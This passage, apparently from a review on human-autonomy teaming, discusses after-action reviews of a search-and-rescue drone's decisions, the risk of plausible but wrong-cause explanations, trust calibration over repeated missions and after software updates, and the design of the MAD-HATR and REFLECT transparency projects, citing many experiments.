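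No experiment described here tested whether over-trusting operators behave this way, but a designer can guard against it with fairly little effort. The control could apply only to progress reports and routine reasons, so that deviations, known weaknesses and requests for a decision always appear. It could also return to its normal setting at the start of every mission, so that an operator who wants less information has to choose it again under that day's conditions. She might choose differently in fog, or on a mountainside with more trees than usual.

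## What does a review after the task add?

If the operator turned off the display of the drone's reasons during the flight, or had no time to read them, she can still read them afterward, as long as the drone recorded them. In this after-action review, or debrief, she can pause the recording where the drone surprised her, check what information it had at that moment, and compare its action with the alternatives. During the flight, she had at most a few seconds for this, with two search parties on the radio.

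The review comes too late to help with the search she has just finished, so it is useful only if it helps her predict the drone's behavior better next time or leads somebody to fix the drone.

### A drone leaves its search area

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to give soldiers feedback after training. A leader collects data on the exercise, asks open questions until the group agrees on what happened, and finishes with a plan for the next exercise. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure for one person who wants to judge when to rely on an agent. A facilitator first sets the rules and explains the agent's objective. For each of the agent's decisions, the person then works through what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what she would change. At the end she draws lessons from all the decisions.

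Suppose the rescue team agreed at the briefing that the drone must ask before leaving the search area. At 14:15 it crossed the boundary without asking, and it returned five minutes later. The operator was dealing with an injury and saw only its track on the map. The drone's log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:12 | Warm shape in gully 7, moving east; 40 per cent chance of a person |
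| 14:13 | Search paused, tracking started |
| 14:15 | Position 20 metres outside search area |
| 14:19 | Shape classified as deer, tracking ended |
| 14:20 | Position inside search area, search resumed |

The facilitator might be a colleague who wasn't on the search. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a guide for health-care teams, advises the leader to reinforce what went well and to avoid blaming anyone for what did not. The operator then describes what she expected, ideally before she sees the log, because she may misremember it afterwards. She says she was waiting for a request on her tablet. The facilitator checks this against the plan stored in the drone, in case somebody entered the boundary wrongly.

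Next they establish what happened from the log and the video, and then they ask why. Military debriefs typically sort errors into perception, decision-making and execution, according to Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*. All three could produce the same track on the map:

| Kind of error | Possible cause | What the records would show |
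|---|---|---|
| Perception | The position sensor placed the drone inside the area | A logged position that doesn't match the landmarks in the video |
| Decision | The drone followed the shape without applying the boundary rule | A correct position outside the area, with tracking on and no request |
| Execution | A gust carried the drone across | Motors pushing back towards the area |

The log is consistent with a decision error, but it doesn't show why the drone didn't send a request. Suppose the developers find that the software applies the boundary rule only when it chooses a new place to search, and that tracking uses a separate routine without the rule. The drone could have hovered at the boundary and sent a request, or marked the animal's last position and continued searching the gully, but the tracking routine contains neither option.

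In their first study, Dodge and colleagues asked participants whether they would let the agent make, on their behalf, the decisions they had just reviewed, and whether they would let it make that category of decision. The operator might be happy for the drone to follow warm shapes, but only inside the area. The review has taught her an exception to the rule she learned in the briefing, so until somebody changes the software, she should expect the drone to follow anything warm that moves, even across the boundary, without asking.

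The review should also cover the operator's own part in the incident. Shaikh and Eppich suggest that debriefs in clinical simulation should ask people how they responded to incorrect AI. The operator saw the track leave the area and waited five minutes. The delay did no harm this time, but it would have been a serious mistake if a rescue helicopter had been flying up the next valley.

### The evidence from human teams

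There is good evidence that debriefs help human teams. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples containing 2,136 individuals or teams. Debriefing improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations over control conditions. The debriefs took about 18 minutes on average, which is short for an effect of this size.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the effect as a 25 per cent improvement, and later papers repeat the figure. It seems to refer to a gain in rank rather than a 25 per cent rise in scores. All the percentages they report match a calculation in which the average debriefed team outperforms about 75 per cent of the control teams, 25 percentage points above the middle. The practical gain depends on how widely teams differ. If all rescue teams take between 50 and 60 minutes to search a gully, moving up 25 points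 might save only a couple of minutes.

Three studies reported extremely large effects, and without them the average falls to 0.54. Removing them lowers the effect even more, from 1.20 to 0.55, for the debriefs found to work best, those in which a whole team discusses its teamwork and researchers measure the team's performance. Many studies also did not assign people to groups at random. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur found a somewhat larger overall effect of 0.79, as Muñoz et al. (2022) report. The benefit to human teams therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain.

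Video and other multimedia aids added surprisingly little to debriefs, which had an effect of 0.66 with them and 0.62 without. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli suggest that the debriefs in these studies may have been good enough without them. People can also say what they were thinking without a recording, but a drone can't provide any information for the debrief unless it kept a record. Recordings may therefore be more useful when a teammate is a machine, but the meta-analysis doesn't test this.

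### Why the effect may not carry over

Two human teammates can both change their behavior after a debrief. If a colleague learns that the operator was waiting for a radio call, he can promise to call next time. The drone will cross the boundary again unless somebody changes its software or settings. Without such a change, any improvement has to come from the operator alone. Nobody knows how much of the effect of debriefs in human teams comes from one member learning about another. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli leave open whether debriefs work through shared mental models, better teamwork, confidence or clearer goals.

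Their definition of a debrief also excludes much of what a designer might build. Participants must take an active part in working out the lessons rather than passively receive feedback, the purpose must be to learn, not to judge, the discussion must concern specific events, and the information must come from more than one source. An operator who reads a page headed "Why I left the search area" has not had a debrief, so the figure of 0.67 does not apply to her. The review of the boundary crossing comes closer, because she states her expectation, examines the log and works out the lesson.

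People who fear punishment tend to share less information and become defensive, which is why debriefs need to be clearly for learning. Machines may have one advantage here, because the drone's log is the same whoever gets the blame. But the operator may still keep quiet about the five minutes she waited, and a manufacturer may be slow to release records that expose a fault.

In *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser examined 91 studies of human debriefs and found that people typically used technology to help them carry out the task or the review. Treating the technology as a teammate whose decisions need reviewing is a different use that needs its own evidence.

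### Finding an agent's faults

Dodge and colleagues first tried their procedure in two qualitative studies with an agent that played a strategy game. Participants reported that it helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent. Those who saw the agent's predictions could sometimes show that the predictions were false. The studies had no comparison group, so they could not establish whether the procedure helped people find more faults.

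Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran that comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. Their 65 participants had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They watched an agent lose a game in which two sides buy soldiers and try to destroy each other's bases. The replay paused before two decisions, and the participants predicted what the agent would do. After seeing its move, they examined a diagram of its reasoning and marked anything that looked wrong.

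The diagram showed five of the 20 actions the agent had considered: the two it ranked highest, one from the middle and the two it ranked lowest. For each action, it showed the agent's predictions of the opponent's reply, the resulting position and the chance of winning. Participants could compare the chosen action with alternatives, which would be hard during a live game. The diagrams contained ten known faults. For example, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent's only suitable building could produce just one.

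Both groups saw the same diagrams. The 33 participants who followed the review procedure had to explain what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label the problems they found. The other 32 described what the agent had done and then searched the diagram in any order.

| Average result | With the review procedure | Without it |
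|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault | 18% | 12% |

The first group found about three times as many of the faults. Khanna and colleagues say its members were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. A larger share of their reports was also correct, so the gain did not come simply from reporting everything as a problem. They still missed three-quarters of the faults, and most of the problems they reported matched none of the ten. A rescue service that passed all these reports to its developers would waste much of their time.

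The experiment shows that the whole package helped, but not which part of it. The review group also spent more time on the task, which may explain some of the gain. Participants whose labels referred to AI concepts, counting errors or the rules of the game tended to score higher, but this may be because people who understood the diagram better wrote better labels. Khanna and colleagues had also exaggerated some faults because people in early trials could hardly find them.

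A larger gap for human-autonomy teams is that the participants only assessed the agent for faults and never played alongside it, so the experiment doesn't show that finding a fault improves later teamwork. Gu and colleagues planned a closer test in the video game Minecraft, where a person and an agent would build a house together three times, with or without a review after each attempt. The researchers would insert random errors into the agent's perception, decisions or actions to see whether people could identify the cause. Their paper describes the software and the experimental plan but has no results.

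Khanna and colleagues distinguish a failure, which is a decision that a knowledgeable person finds inadequate, from a fault, which is the erroneous reasoning behind it. A fault can also produce a good outcome. If the warm shape had been the hiker, the search would have succeeded even though the tracking routine lacked the boundary rule. A team that reviews only the tasks that went badly will miss faults like this. It will also miss errors nobody discovers, such as a gully wrongly reported clear in a search that never found the hiker.

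### Plausible explanations with the wrong cause

A review can teach the operator something false. Suppose the drone left the search area because its tracking routine had no boundary rule, and it would also have followed a shape with a 5 per cent chance of being a person. A language model that reads the plan and the log might write, "The drone left the search area because the shape might have been the hiker, and finding him had priority." This explanation is fluent and its facts match the records, but it gives the wrong cause. An operator who accepts it will wrongly expect the drone to stay inside the area when it detects a probable sheep.

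Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that an explanation of a robot that works among people must accurately represent how the robot operates, rather than offer a plausible interpretation of its behaviour. In an example they borrow from philosophy, someone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't cause the height. An explanation fitted to the drone's past flights could likewise predict many of its actions without identifying what produces them. Such an explanation is likely to fail when conditions change, which is when the operator most needs it. Their argument is conceptual, however, and a rough interpretation may be enough for an operator who only wants to know where the drone will be in ten minutes.

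Some records reveal more about causes than others. Video from the drone's camera shows what was in front of it, but not what its software detected. When the operator watches the replay, she may recognise the deer at once, especially since she already knows the outcome, and wonder why the drone took seven minutes. The log entry for 14:12, which records a 40 per cent chance, shows that the software was still uncertain then.

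A log gives better evidence of the cause if the software that makes the decision also writes the entry. Even then, it contains only what the designers chose to record. The entries for the boundary crossing include no check of the boundary rule, which could mean that no check took place or that the software never logs such checks. The operator can't tell which from the log, so the team needed the developers to find the cause.

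Generated explanations are the easiest to read but the least certain to be true. Gu and colleagues built software that combines all three kinds of record. It plays the person's and the agent's videos side by side, marks the agent's decisions on a timeline, and lets the person question GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The model receives the log, a description of the agent and the current time in the video, but not the video itself. In their example, a player notices the agent still chopping wood when she already has enough for the whole house. She asks GPT-4 which phase of its program the agent was in. She can check the answer against the log, where the agent records its phase and the branch of the program it is following.

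Gu and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred a language model's explanations to rule-based ones, and another in which a model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate. If both findings hold generally, people may prefer an explanation that is wrong. Language models have improved since those studies, which date from 2023 and 2024, but even a perfect model could not recover a cause missing from the log. An agent built on a language model can also write the account of its own work, but the operator still needs to check it.

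Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, likewise warn that explanations given after the event can be incomplete or misleading. They add that people often overestimate how well they understand something, so an operator's feeling that the boundary crossing now makes sense is poor evidence that she has found its cause. She could ask which log entry supports each part of the explanation. No entry would support "finding him had priority", because the phrase comes from the briefing.

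A stronger check is to run the decision again with one fact changed. If the drone's inputs and the same version of its software have been saved, the team can lower the chance of a person from 40 to 5 per cent. If the simulated drone still crosses the boundary, the chance of finding the hiker didn't cause it to cross. The team would need to repeat the run several times if the software includes some randomness. A small rescue service probably can't do this itself, but it could send the files to the manufacturer.

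### Explaining a failure to repair trust

After the boundary crossing, the operator may trust the drone less in everything it does. An explanation can and should repair some of that trust, because a missing rule in the tracking routine is no reason to doubt the drone's reports on open slopes. But it should also leave her more cautious about tracking. If an explanation restored all her trust while the software stayed the same, her trust would be worse calibrated than before.

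The cause determines which part of her trust should recover. Arnold and colleagues point out that a robot may drop an object because its gripper slipped, which is a reason to doubt its grip, or because it wrongly registered a request to drop the object, which is a reason to doubt its understanding of instructions. They also describe a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles to discourage littering. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to summon the police, but the buttons did not call them, and the robot continued on its route. A truthful explanation would have made clear that she should never count on the robot to get help, so it would not have restored her confidence that it could. Ideally, she would have received that explanation before the fight.

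Trust ratings alone can't show whether an explanation worked, because a false one may raise them just as much. The calibration training in Johnson's experiment kept trust steadier without improving performance, and an explanation after a failure could do the same. A better test would be to give the operator two new cases, one where the fault matters and one where it doesn't. She should watch the drone closely when it tracks a deer near the boundary and leave it alone when it searches an empty meadow.

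### Correcting the operator or the agent

The review has so far corrected the operator's mental model, which the team can do the same evening. She now predicts the drone correctly, but she and every other operator still have to watch it whenever it tracks something near the boundary. Correcting the drone would remove that work, but it takes longer and requires a more detailed explanation. The operator can plan the next search once she knows that the drone follows warm shapes across the boundary, while the developers also need to know which routine lacks the rule. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) applies this more demanding standard to explanations of agents trained by trial and error.

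Gu and colleagues propose using the transcript of a review to update the agent, possibly by having a language model rewrite its program. The operator's questions would then help improve the agent with little extra effort from her. But a false explanation would also do more harm. If the transcript wrongly attributes the drone's mistake to the priority given to finding the hiker, the update might lower that priority. The drone would then search less urgently and still follow deer across the boundary.

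Until there is a fix, the next briefing should include the warning about tracking so that operators who missed the review hear it. Once the developers have added and tested the rule, the team has to withdraw the warning and tell operators about the change, as it would about any other update.

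## How do trust and the need for information change over repeated missions?

Each review slightly changes the opinion of the drone that the operator brings to the next briefing. Over many missions, these changes add up to her trust in it. She also learns how it usually behaves, which should allow shorter briefings and fewer messages. But as her trust grows, she has less reason to check whether what she learned is still true.

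### Trust as a running estimate

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as an estimate that a person revises whenever she sees a robot succeed or fail. In their model, α stands for her good experiences with the robot, β for her bad ones, and

trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The amounts differ from person to person, but for most people a failure adds more than a success.

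Suppose an operator starts with α = 100 and β = 50, which puts her trust at 67 per cent. If each success adds 20 to α and each failure adds 50 to β, one success raises her trust to 71 per cent, while one failure lowers it to 50. After 100 tasks, 70 of them successful, α is 1500, β is 1550, and her trust is 49 per cent. Another failure would lower it by less than one percentage point.

Her trust has settled, but it isn't calibrated, and more missions would not correct this. If she used it to estimate how often the drone succeeds, her estimate would be about 20 points too low, because she counts a failure two and a half times as heavily as a success.

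Guo and Yang tested the model on data from *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017). In that experiment, participants steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats, with help from an automated detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. The average person's trust levelled off over 100 trials, which took about an hour. Given a trust rating after each of the first ten trials and every tenth trial from then on, the model predicted the ratings of 39 participants to within about 7 points out of 100. Two older models were off by 10 and 14 points.

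Some people did not fit the pattern. The trust of those Guo and Yang call oscillators kept rising and falling, while the disbelievers reported very low trust almost throughout, however well the detector did. In a follow-up study with 130 people, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) tested whether a survey taken beforehand could predict a person's type. A rescue service would want to know a new operator's type, since a disbeliever will probably not come to trust a good drone just by flying it more often.

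### What one mistake costs

How much people revise their trust depends on more than whether the agent was right. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants chose, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of trial, except two that hardly ever occurred.

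| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Roughly three pieces of good advice restored the trust lost to one piece of bad advice. Bad advice reduced trust more when participants followed it and got the answer wrong than when they ignored it and got the answer right, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. The researchers call this outcome bias.

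A rescue operator might make the same error. If the drone wrongly reports a gully clear but a search party happens to walk through it and finds the hiker, she may forgive the mistake because the search succeeded, even though she should expect the drone to repeat it. A review can correct for this by counting the drone's wrong reports separately from the result of the search.

Transparency may also soften the effect of mistakes. In the drone experiment, Yang and colleagues found that a more transparent detector might reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore a system after repeated false alarms. One plausible reason is that a false alarm damages an agent's credibility less if the agent reported low confidence when it raised the alarm.

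### Clear weather and fog

An operator who knows exactly how reliable an agent is overall can still do worse than one who knows when it is reliable. Suppose the drone has to tell whether a warm shape is a person. It is right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, and the two are equally common, so it is right 70 per cent of the time overall. The operator can judge the pictures herself with 75 per cent accuracy in either weather.

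| What the operator does | Clear weather | Fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every report | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Knows only the average, so always judges for herself | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Knows the split, so relies on the drone only in clear weather | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

The operator in the second row knows exactly how good the drone is on average and is better than that herself, so she reasonably never relies on it. But over 200 shapes she makes 15 more wrong decisions than the operator in the third row, who has the same drone and the same eyesight.

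A briefing can give the split in one sentence, along with the day's forecast, but learning it from experience takes longer. If an operator sees five reports in fog, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least four will be right, and she could then easily conclude that fog makes no difference. If she sees 20, the chance that at least 16 will be right is below one in a hundred. A small rescue team may need several winters to collect that many reports, so pooling records with other teams would help.

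The experiment in Shaw (2022), *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had a similar structure, except that reliability varied between drones instead of with the weather. Each of 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Half of the students were told each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback on their performance after every response.

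Students who had one unreliable drone and no such information trusted all four drones about equally. The information led students to trust the unreliable drone less than the others, but it didn't clearly improve their decisions. So knowing the split, as in the example, doesn't guarantee a score of 82.5 per cent. An operator may know that fog is a problem and still accept a report in fog because she is busy. The informed students also received both figures beforehand (as in a briefing) and feedback (as in a review), so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed.

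### Outcomes that nobody sees

An operator can learn from the drone's reports only if she finds out whether they were right. Participants in the picture experiment could always work out whether the aid was right, even when they rejected its advice, because there were only two pictures and they knew whether their own answer was correct. On a mountain, someone has to go and check whether the drone's report was right.

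| The drone's report | What the operator does | Does anyone find out? |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible person" | Sends a party | Yes |
| "Possible person" | Dismisses it | No |
| "Clear" | Sends a party anyway | Yes |
| "Clear" | Crosses the gully off | No |

An operator's unjustified distrust of a drone can last for years if nobody checks the sightings she dismisses. Suppose her first few search flights are in fog and half of the drone's sightings turn out to be rocks. She decides to send a party only when she can see a person in the picture herself. When the weather clears, the drone becomes a better judge than she is, but she still dismisses the sightings she disagrees with. Nobody visits those places, so she doesn't find out when she is wrong. Over-trust persists in a similar way when she crosses gullies off the search list because the drone reports nothing there. She learns that it missed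 a hiker only if he is found later.

The review can recover some of these outcomes. If a farmer finds the hiker in gully 8 the next morning, and the hiker's phone shows that he had been there since noon, the team can mark every report the drone made on gully 8 that afternoon as right or wrong, including any sighting the operator dismissed, if the drone's log keeps it. The service could also send someone to check a sample of the unresolved reports soon after the search, before a sheep or a casualty has had time to move.

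Some evidence suggests that such feedback helps. Shaw cites earlier work by Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce in which feedback on performance led people to make fewer poor decisions about when to use automation. If a team reviews only what the operator did with the drone's advice, she would miss this benefit in the cases where she did nothing, which are the ones where she needs it most.

### Eight rounds with the same agent

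Most of these experiments paired one person with one machine and relied on trust ratings. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, also measured what people did. Each of the 19 teams had two students and one pre-programmed agent. In each of eight six-minute rounds, the team placed pins on a map of Denver to show where crime-prevention resources should go. The agent placed 12 of the pins, and either student could move them. In some rounds the agent gave its reasons and level of certainty, and in others it gave neither.

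Students reported less trust in the agent when it gave no reasons (p < .001). They also left about a third of a pin fewer of the agent's 12 pins in place, but this was not a reliable difference (p = .092). Explanations therefore had a clearer effect on reported trust than on reliance on the agent's advice. But the experiment was small, and its results are compatible with anything from no effect on reliance to a drop of about 0.7 pins. Eloy and colleagues also note that two people had to more or less agree before either moved a pin, which may have hidden some individual distrust.

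Over the eight rounds, trust in the agent stayed level while reliance fell slightly, by about 0.8 pins. Growing complacency would have increased reliance. The students also rated their team's performance higher as the rounds went on, so they may have become more confident in their own placements. The study doesn't show whether the pins they moved were the bad ones, and Eloy and colleagues had not yet analysed in detail how trust developed over time.

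The students wore caps that used infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. Areas associated with mental effort were more active when the agent gave no reasons, although the students did not report reliably more mental demand. If that holds up, leaving out an explanation can add mental effort, because people then have to work out for themselves whether to believe the agent. The students also trusted each other less in those rounds, perhaps because they had less to discuss without the agent's reasons.

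Trust based on experience may also have different effects from trust based on explanations. Eloy and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated drone swarm in which trust based mainly on reliability made people rely on the swarm more, while trust based on transparency made them better at rejecting its wrong recommendations. An operator whose trust comes only from many successful flights may therefore be poorly prepared for the first failure.

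*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of how trust develops over much longer periods than eight rounds in one afternoon. Its main new idea is relationship equity, an emotional resource that predicts the level of goodwill between two partners. An operator with plenty of goodwill towards her drone might overlook an odd detour that would have alarmed her in the first week.

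That would be sensible if the detour was a one-off. If it was the first sign of a failing position sensor, she would take longer to find out because of her goodwill. The theory allows for both lowering the expectations of people who trust too much and repairing the trust of people who trust too little. But to apply it, someone has to know whether an operator trusts too much or too little, and they can't tell that from her goodwill.

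### Does an experienced operator need less information?

The argument for giving operators less information over time is that the team's common ground grows. An operator on her first flight needs to be told that the drone works down a gully from the top. By the twentieth, she has seen it do so dozens of times, and the message only adds clutter. Experience can evidently replace some instruction, as it did within about two rounds in the surveillance game run by Bowers and colleagues.

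Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues (2022) argue in *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust* that trust is most at stake when people first meet an agent and when it does something unexpected. As long as the agent behaves as people predict, they become confident in it and are less likely to question how it decides. This supports giving a lot of explanation at the start, little during routine missions, and more again after a surprise.

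However, the schedule depends on a problem surprising the operator, which is less likely when she is confident because she looks less closely. Warnings about known weaknesses should therefore stay, no matter how experienced she is.

Rare failures are another reason for caution. If a fault appears on one flight in 200, an operator who has flown 40 times has about an 82 per cent chance of never having seen it. After 100 flights, the chance is still about 61 per cent. If she hasn't seen it, she may take its absence as evidence that the drone doesn't have the fault. She can then learn about it only from training, the briefing or other people's reviews.

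The operator may also forget what she has learned. If she learned about fog in November and next flies in it in March, a reminder takes only ten seconds. If the drone keeps a list of what each operator has learned, the list should include dates so that the fuller message returns after a long gap. A count of her flights would not be enough, because 40 flights in June may not prepare her for January.

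A team also loses common ground when the people who built it leave. A relief operator has flown none of the earlier missions, though she may have heard plenty about the drone from colleagues. *TIP* (2023), a study of pairs of people who worked with two drones, found that a model of trust that included what teammates told each other fitted people's ratings better than one based on direct experience alone. Newcomers can evidently come to trust a drone through what colleagues tell them. They are less likely to learn when it is unreliable, because "it's a good drone" is easier to say than "it's good except in fog and under trees". The relief operator should therefore get the full briefing, even if the rest of the team already knows it.

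The claim that information needs shrink is therefore plausible for routine behaviour, but these experiments measured trust and reliance over time, not how much an operator needed to be told. Until someone measures that, a team could use a quick check at the briefing to decide whether the drone needs to explain its behaviour. The drone can leave out the explanation that day if the operator can say what it will do when it reaches a wooded gully in fog. Otherwise, she still needs the explanation, however many hours she has flown.

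### When an update makes a correct model wrong

All of this assumes that the agent stays the same. Guo and Yang state this assumption explicitly and leave agents that improve over time to later research. But a software update can change the drone overnight without changing the operator's mental model of it.

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the software for bad weather. The drone is now right 90 per cent of the time in fog, but it has begun to mistake sun-warmed rocks for people and is right only 70 per cent of the time in clear weather. Its average accuracy has risen from 70 to 80 per cent, and the manufacturer describes the update as an improvement in the release notes. The table shows how the update affects an operator who is still right 75 per cent of the time on her own.

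| After the update, the operator | Clear weather | Fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her old rule: drone in clear weather, herself in fog | 70% | 75% | 72.5% |
| Knows only the new average and accepts every report | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Knows the new split | 75% | 90% | 82.5% |

The experienced operator's performance falls from 82.5 to 72.5 per cent with a better drone. She now does worse than a newcomer who knows nothing about the weather and accepts everything. She has no reason to doubt her old rule, because it had been right and she had learned it properly.

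Not every update does this. If the drone had improved to 80 per cent in fog and stayed at 90 in clear weather, her old rule would still give her 82.5 per cent, and she would only miss a gain of 2.5 points. The harm comes from new errors in the conditions where people have learned to rely on the agent. A manufacturer should therefore compare an update with the old version in each condition, because a better average can hide such errors.

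An operator might eventually notice on her own that her drone has started making new mistakes. Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days. Trust in a reliable pump rose slowly, then dropped sharply when the pump failed. A faulty pump is easy to see, but an operator who relies on the drone in clear weather learns of its new mistakes only when a search party reaches a warm rock instead of a person. She may blame the first few on bad luck.

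Long experience could make the operator even slower to revise her trust. In the worked example of Guo and Yang's model, her trust had settled at 49 per cent after 100 tasks. If the drone then became 90 per cent reliable and she kept revising her trust in the same way, her trust would take about 130 more tasks to move halfway to its new level. This calculation goes beyond what the model's designers claim for it, and people might well revise their trust faster after a visible change. But the result is consistent with the experiment on human teams in which long-standing crews adapted less well to unexpected obstacles than newly mixed ones.

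The briefing after an update should therefore say which of the operator's habits no longer work. "Check its sightings on sunny rocks yourself, and trust it more in fog" would replace her old rule, but "Improved detection in all weathers" would not. For the next few missions, the drone should also go back to the fuller messages it used when she was new, and the review should start a new record, because 100 flights with the old software no longer show how the drone performs.

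## How would the phases be combined, and has the combination been tested?

After a software update, the operator needs a new rule at the briefing, fuller messages on the next few flights and a new record in the review. Somebody has to decide which phase should provide which information and make sure the phases agree. Two projects set out to do this: MAD-HATR (Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships) and Christopher Miller's REFLECT. Barber and colleagues described MAD-HATR, the more detailed of the two, in 2022, along with an experiment to test it. Searches by project name and author, and by contract number for MAD-HATR, found no published results from either project, so the combination of all four phases appears to be untested.

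### Sorting what the agent can report

MAD-HATR builds on a US Air Force system that helps an operator defend a base against small hostile drones. The system proposes courses of action that use one or more effectors (devices that can stop a drone, such as a jammer). It checks what the rules of engagement allow and which equipment is available, then ranks the options by a weighted score of factors such as threat level and time. The operator can see the permitted actions and their ranking, but the system doesn't explain why an action is unavailable.

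Barber and colleagues start by listing the information the system can already give the operator and what it could give her with further development. They sort the list by SAT level, which exposes gaps. For example, the system could provide more level 3 information by projecting where each hostile drone is heading. They then match each item to Lyons's models and explain how it would help the operator build them. Finally, they choose a medium for each phase, such as text, graphics, icons or speech. The format of the phase limits this choice. A briefing in the form of a five-part military operations order is mostly text, whereas a briefing on a screen can include a map.

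A designer who follows the procedure is unlikely to forget a whole category of information, but the procedure has no rule for what to leave out. Barber and colleagues expect operators to need less on the screen as they gain experience. They would let each operator turn the amount up or down in every phase, so in practice the operator has to decide what she no longer needs to see.

### Authorised actions in every phase

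"Authorised actions" are what the system may do about a particular hostile drone. Suppose the rules at one base allow jamming inside the perimeter fence but forbid it near the runway while an aircraft is landing. The table shows authorised actions across the SAT levels and the four phases.

| Phase | Level 1: what it may do | Level 2: why | Level 3: what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | All the actions the system can ever take | How zones on the map and rules of engagement switch actions on and off | Practice in predicting permissions as a drone moves between zones |
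| Briefing | Today's zones and permissions | No jamming near the runway around 15:00, because a transport aircraft is landing | Jamming allowed there again once the aircraft is down |
| Task | Actions now authorised and prohibited for each drone | The rule of engagement behind each permission or prohibition | Permissions at the drone's projected position |
| Review | What the system was allowed to do each time it acted | Which rule applied, and whether the system applied it correctly | Whether the projected permissions proved right |

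The three entries for the task come from Barber and colleagues, who do not assign them to a phase. But they suggest media that suit live use: a panel that lists the actions, a map where the operator can select a drone, and a speech interface that answers the operator's questions. The other nine entries and the rules about the fence and the runway are illustrations.

An operator who knows the runway rule from training and the landing time from the briefing needs only the message "Jamming prohibited" at 14:58. She can work out the reason herself, and she knows the prohibition will end when the aircraft has landed. If the aircraft arrives twenty minutes early, the same message will puzzle her, so the system has to add the reason.

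Barber and colleagues place authorised actions under Lyons's analytic model, which covers how the agent reaches its decisions. They point out that an unexpected permission can prompt the operator to correct her idea of how the system works. This can happen only if she already had an expectation, which is a good reason to have trainees predict permissions instead of just reading them. Training could also cover the algorithms, but Barber and colleagues think general working principles usually help people more, because the calculations inside modern AI are too complex to follow.

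### Letting the operator set the amount

SoarTech, the company that runs MAD-HATR, proposed in its award abstract to build interfaces that supply this information quickly on demand without making the screen more complex. Operators would adjust the amount of information to what they think they need.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested a control of this kind. In two studies, participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission, with help from automated advice that was sometimes wrong. Each participant worked with low transparency, with high transparency, and with a control for choosing between the two. With the control, participants chose high transparency on 41 per cent of missions. They did so more often when a mission seemed difficult, but the risk attached to the decision made no difference.

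Participants used the advice no more accurately when they chose the level than when it was fixed. This is only weak evidence against letting them choose, because participants in these two studies were no more accurate with the high level than with the low one, so they had little to gain by choosing well. However, when Tatasciore and colleagues combined all their work with this task, a fixed high level improved accuracy and reduced decision time and perceived workload. That result fits poorly with Miller's expectation that information during the task takes up attention.

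If operators of the base defence system also respond to difficulty and ignore risk, they might leave the reasons hidden when the system proposes an action that looks easy to judge but has serious consequences, such as jamming a drone close to the runway. The designer could make the reasons appear automatically for such decisions, whatever level the operator has chosen.

### One store of plays for every phase

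The cells in the table have to be consistent with each other. If someone moves the boundary of the runway zone after the briefing, the live panel and the review have to use the new boundary, and the operator has to be told about the change. If the four sets of material are kept separately, someone will eventually forget to update one.

REFLECT (Robust Ecosystem and Framework for LifECycle Transparency) is better suited to this problem because the tools described in the Inknowvation abstract would all share one hierarchy of plays and plans. In the example, the ban on jamming might be a setting in a play called "protect the landing". The planner would enter it once, and the briefing, live panel and review would all use that entry.

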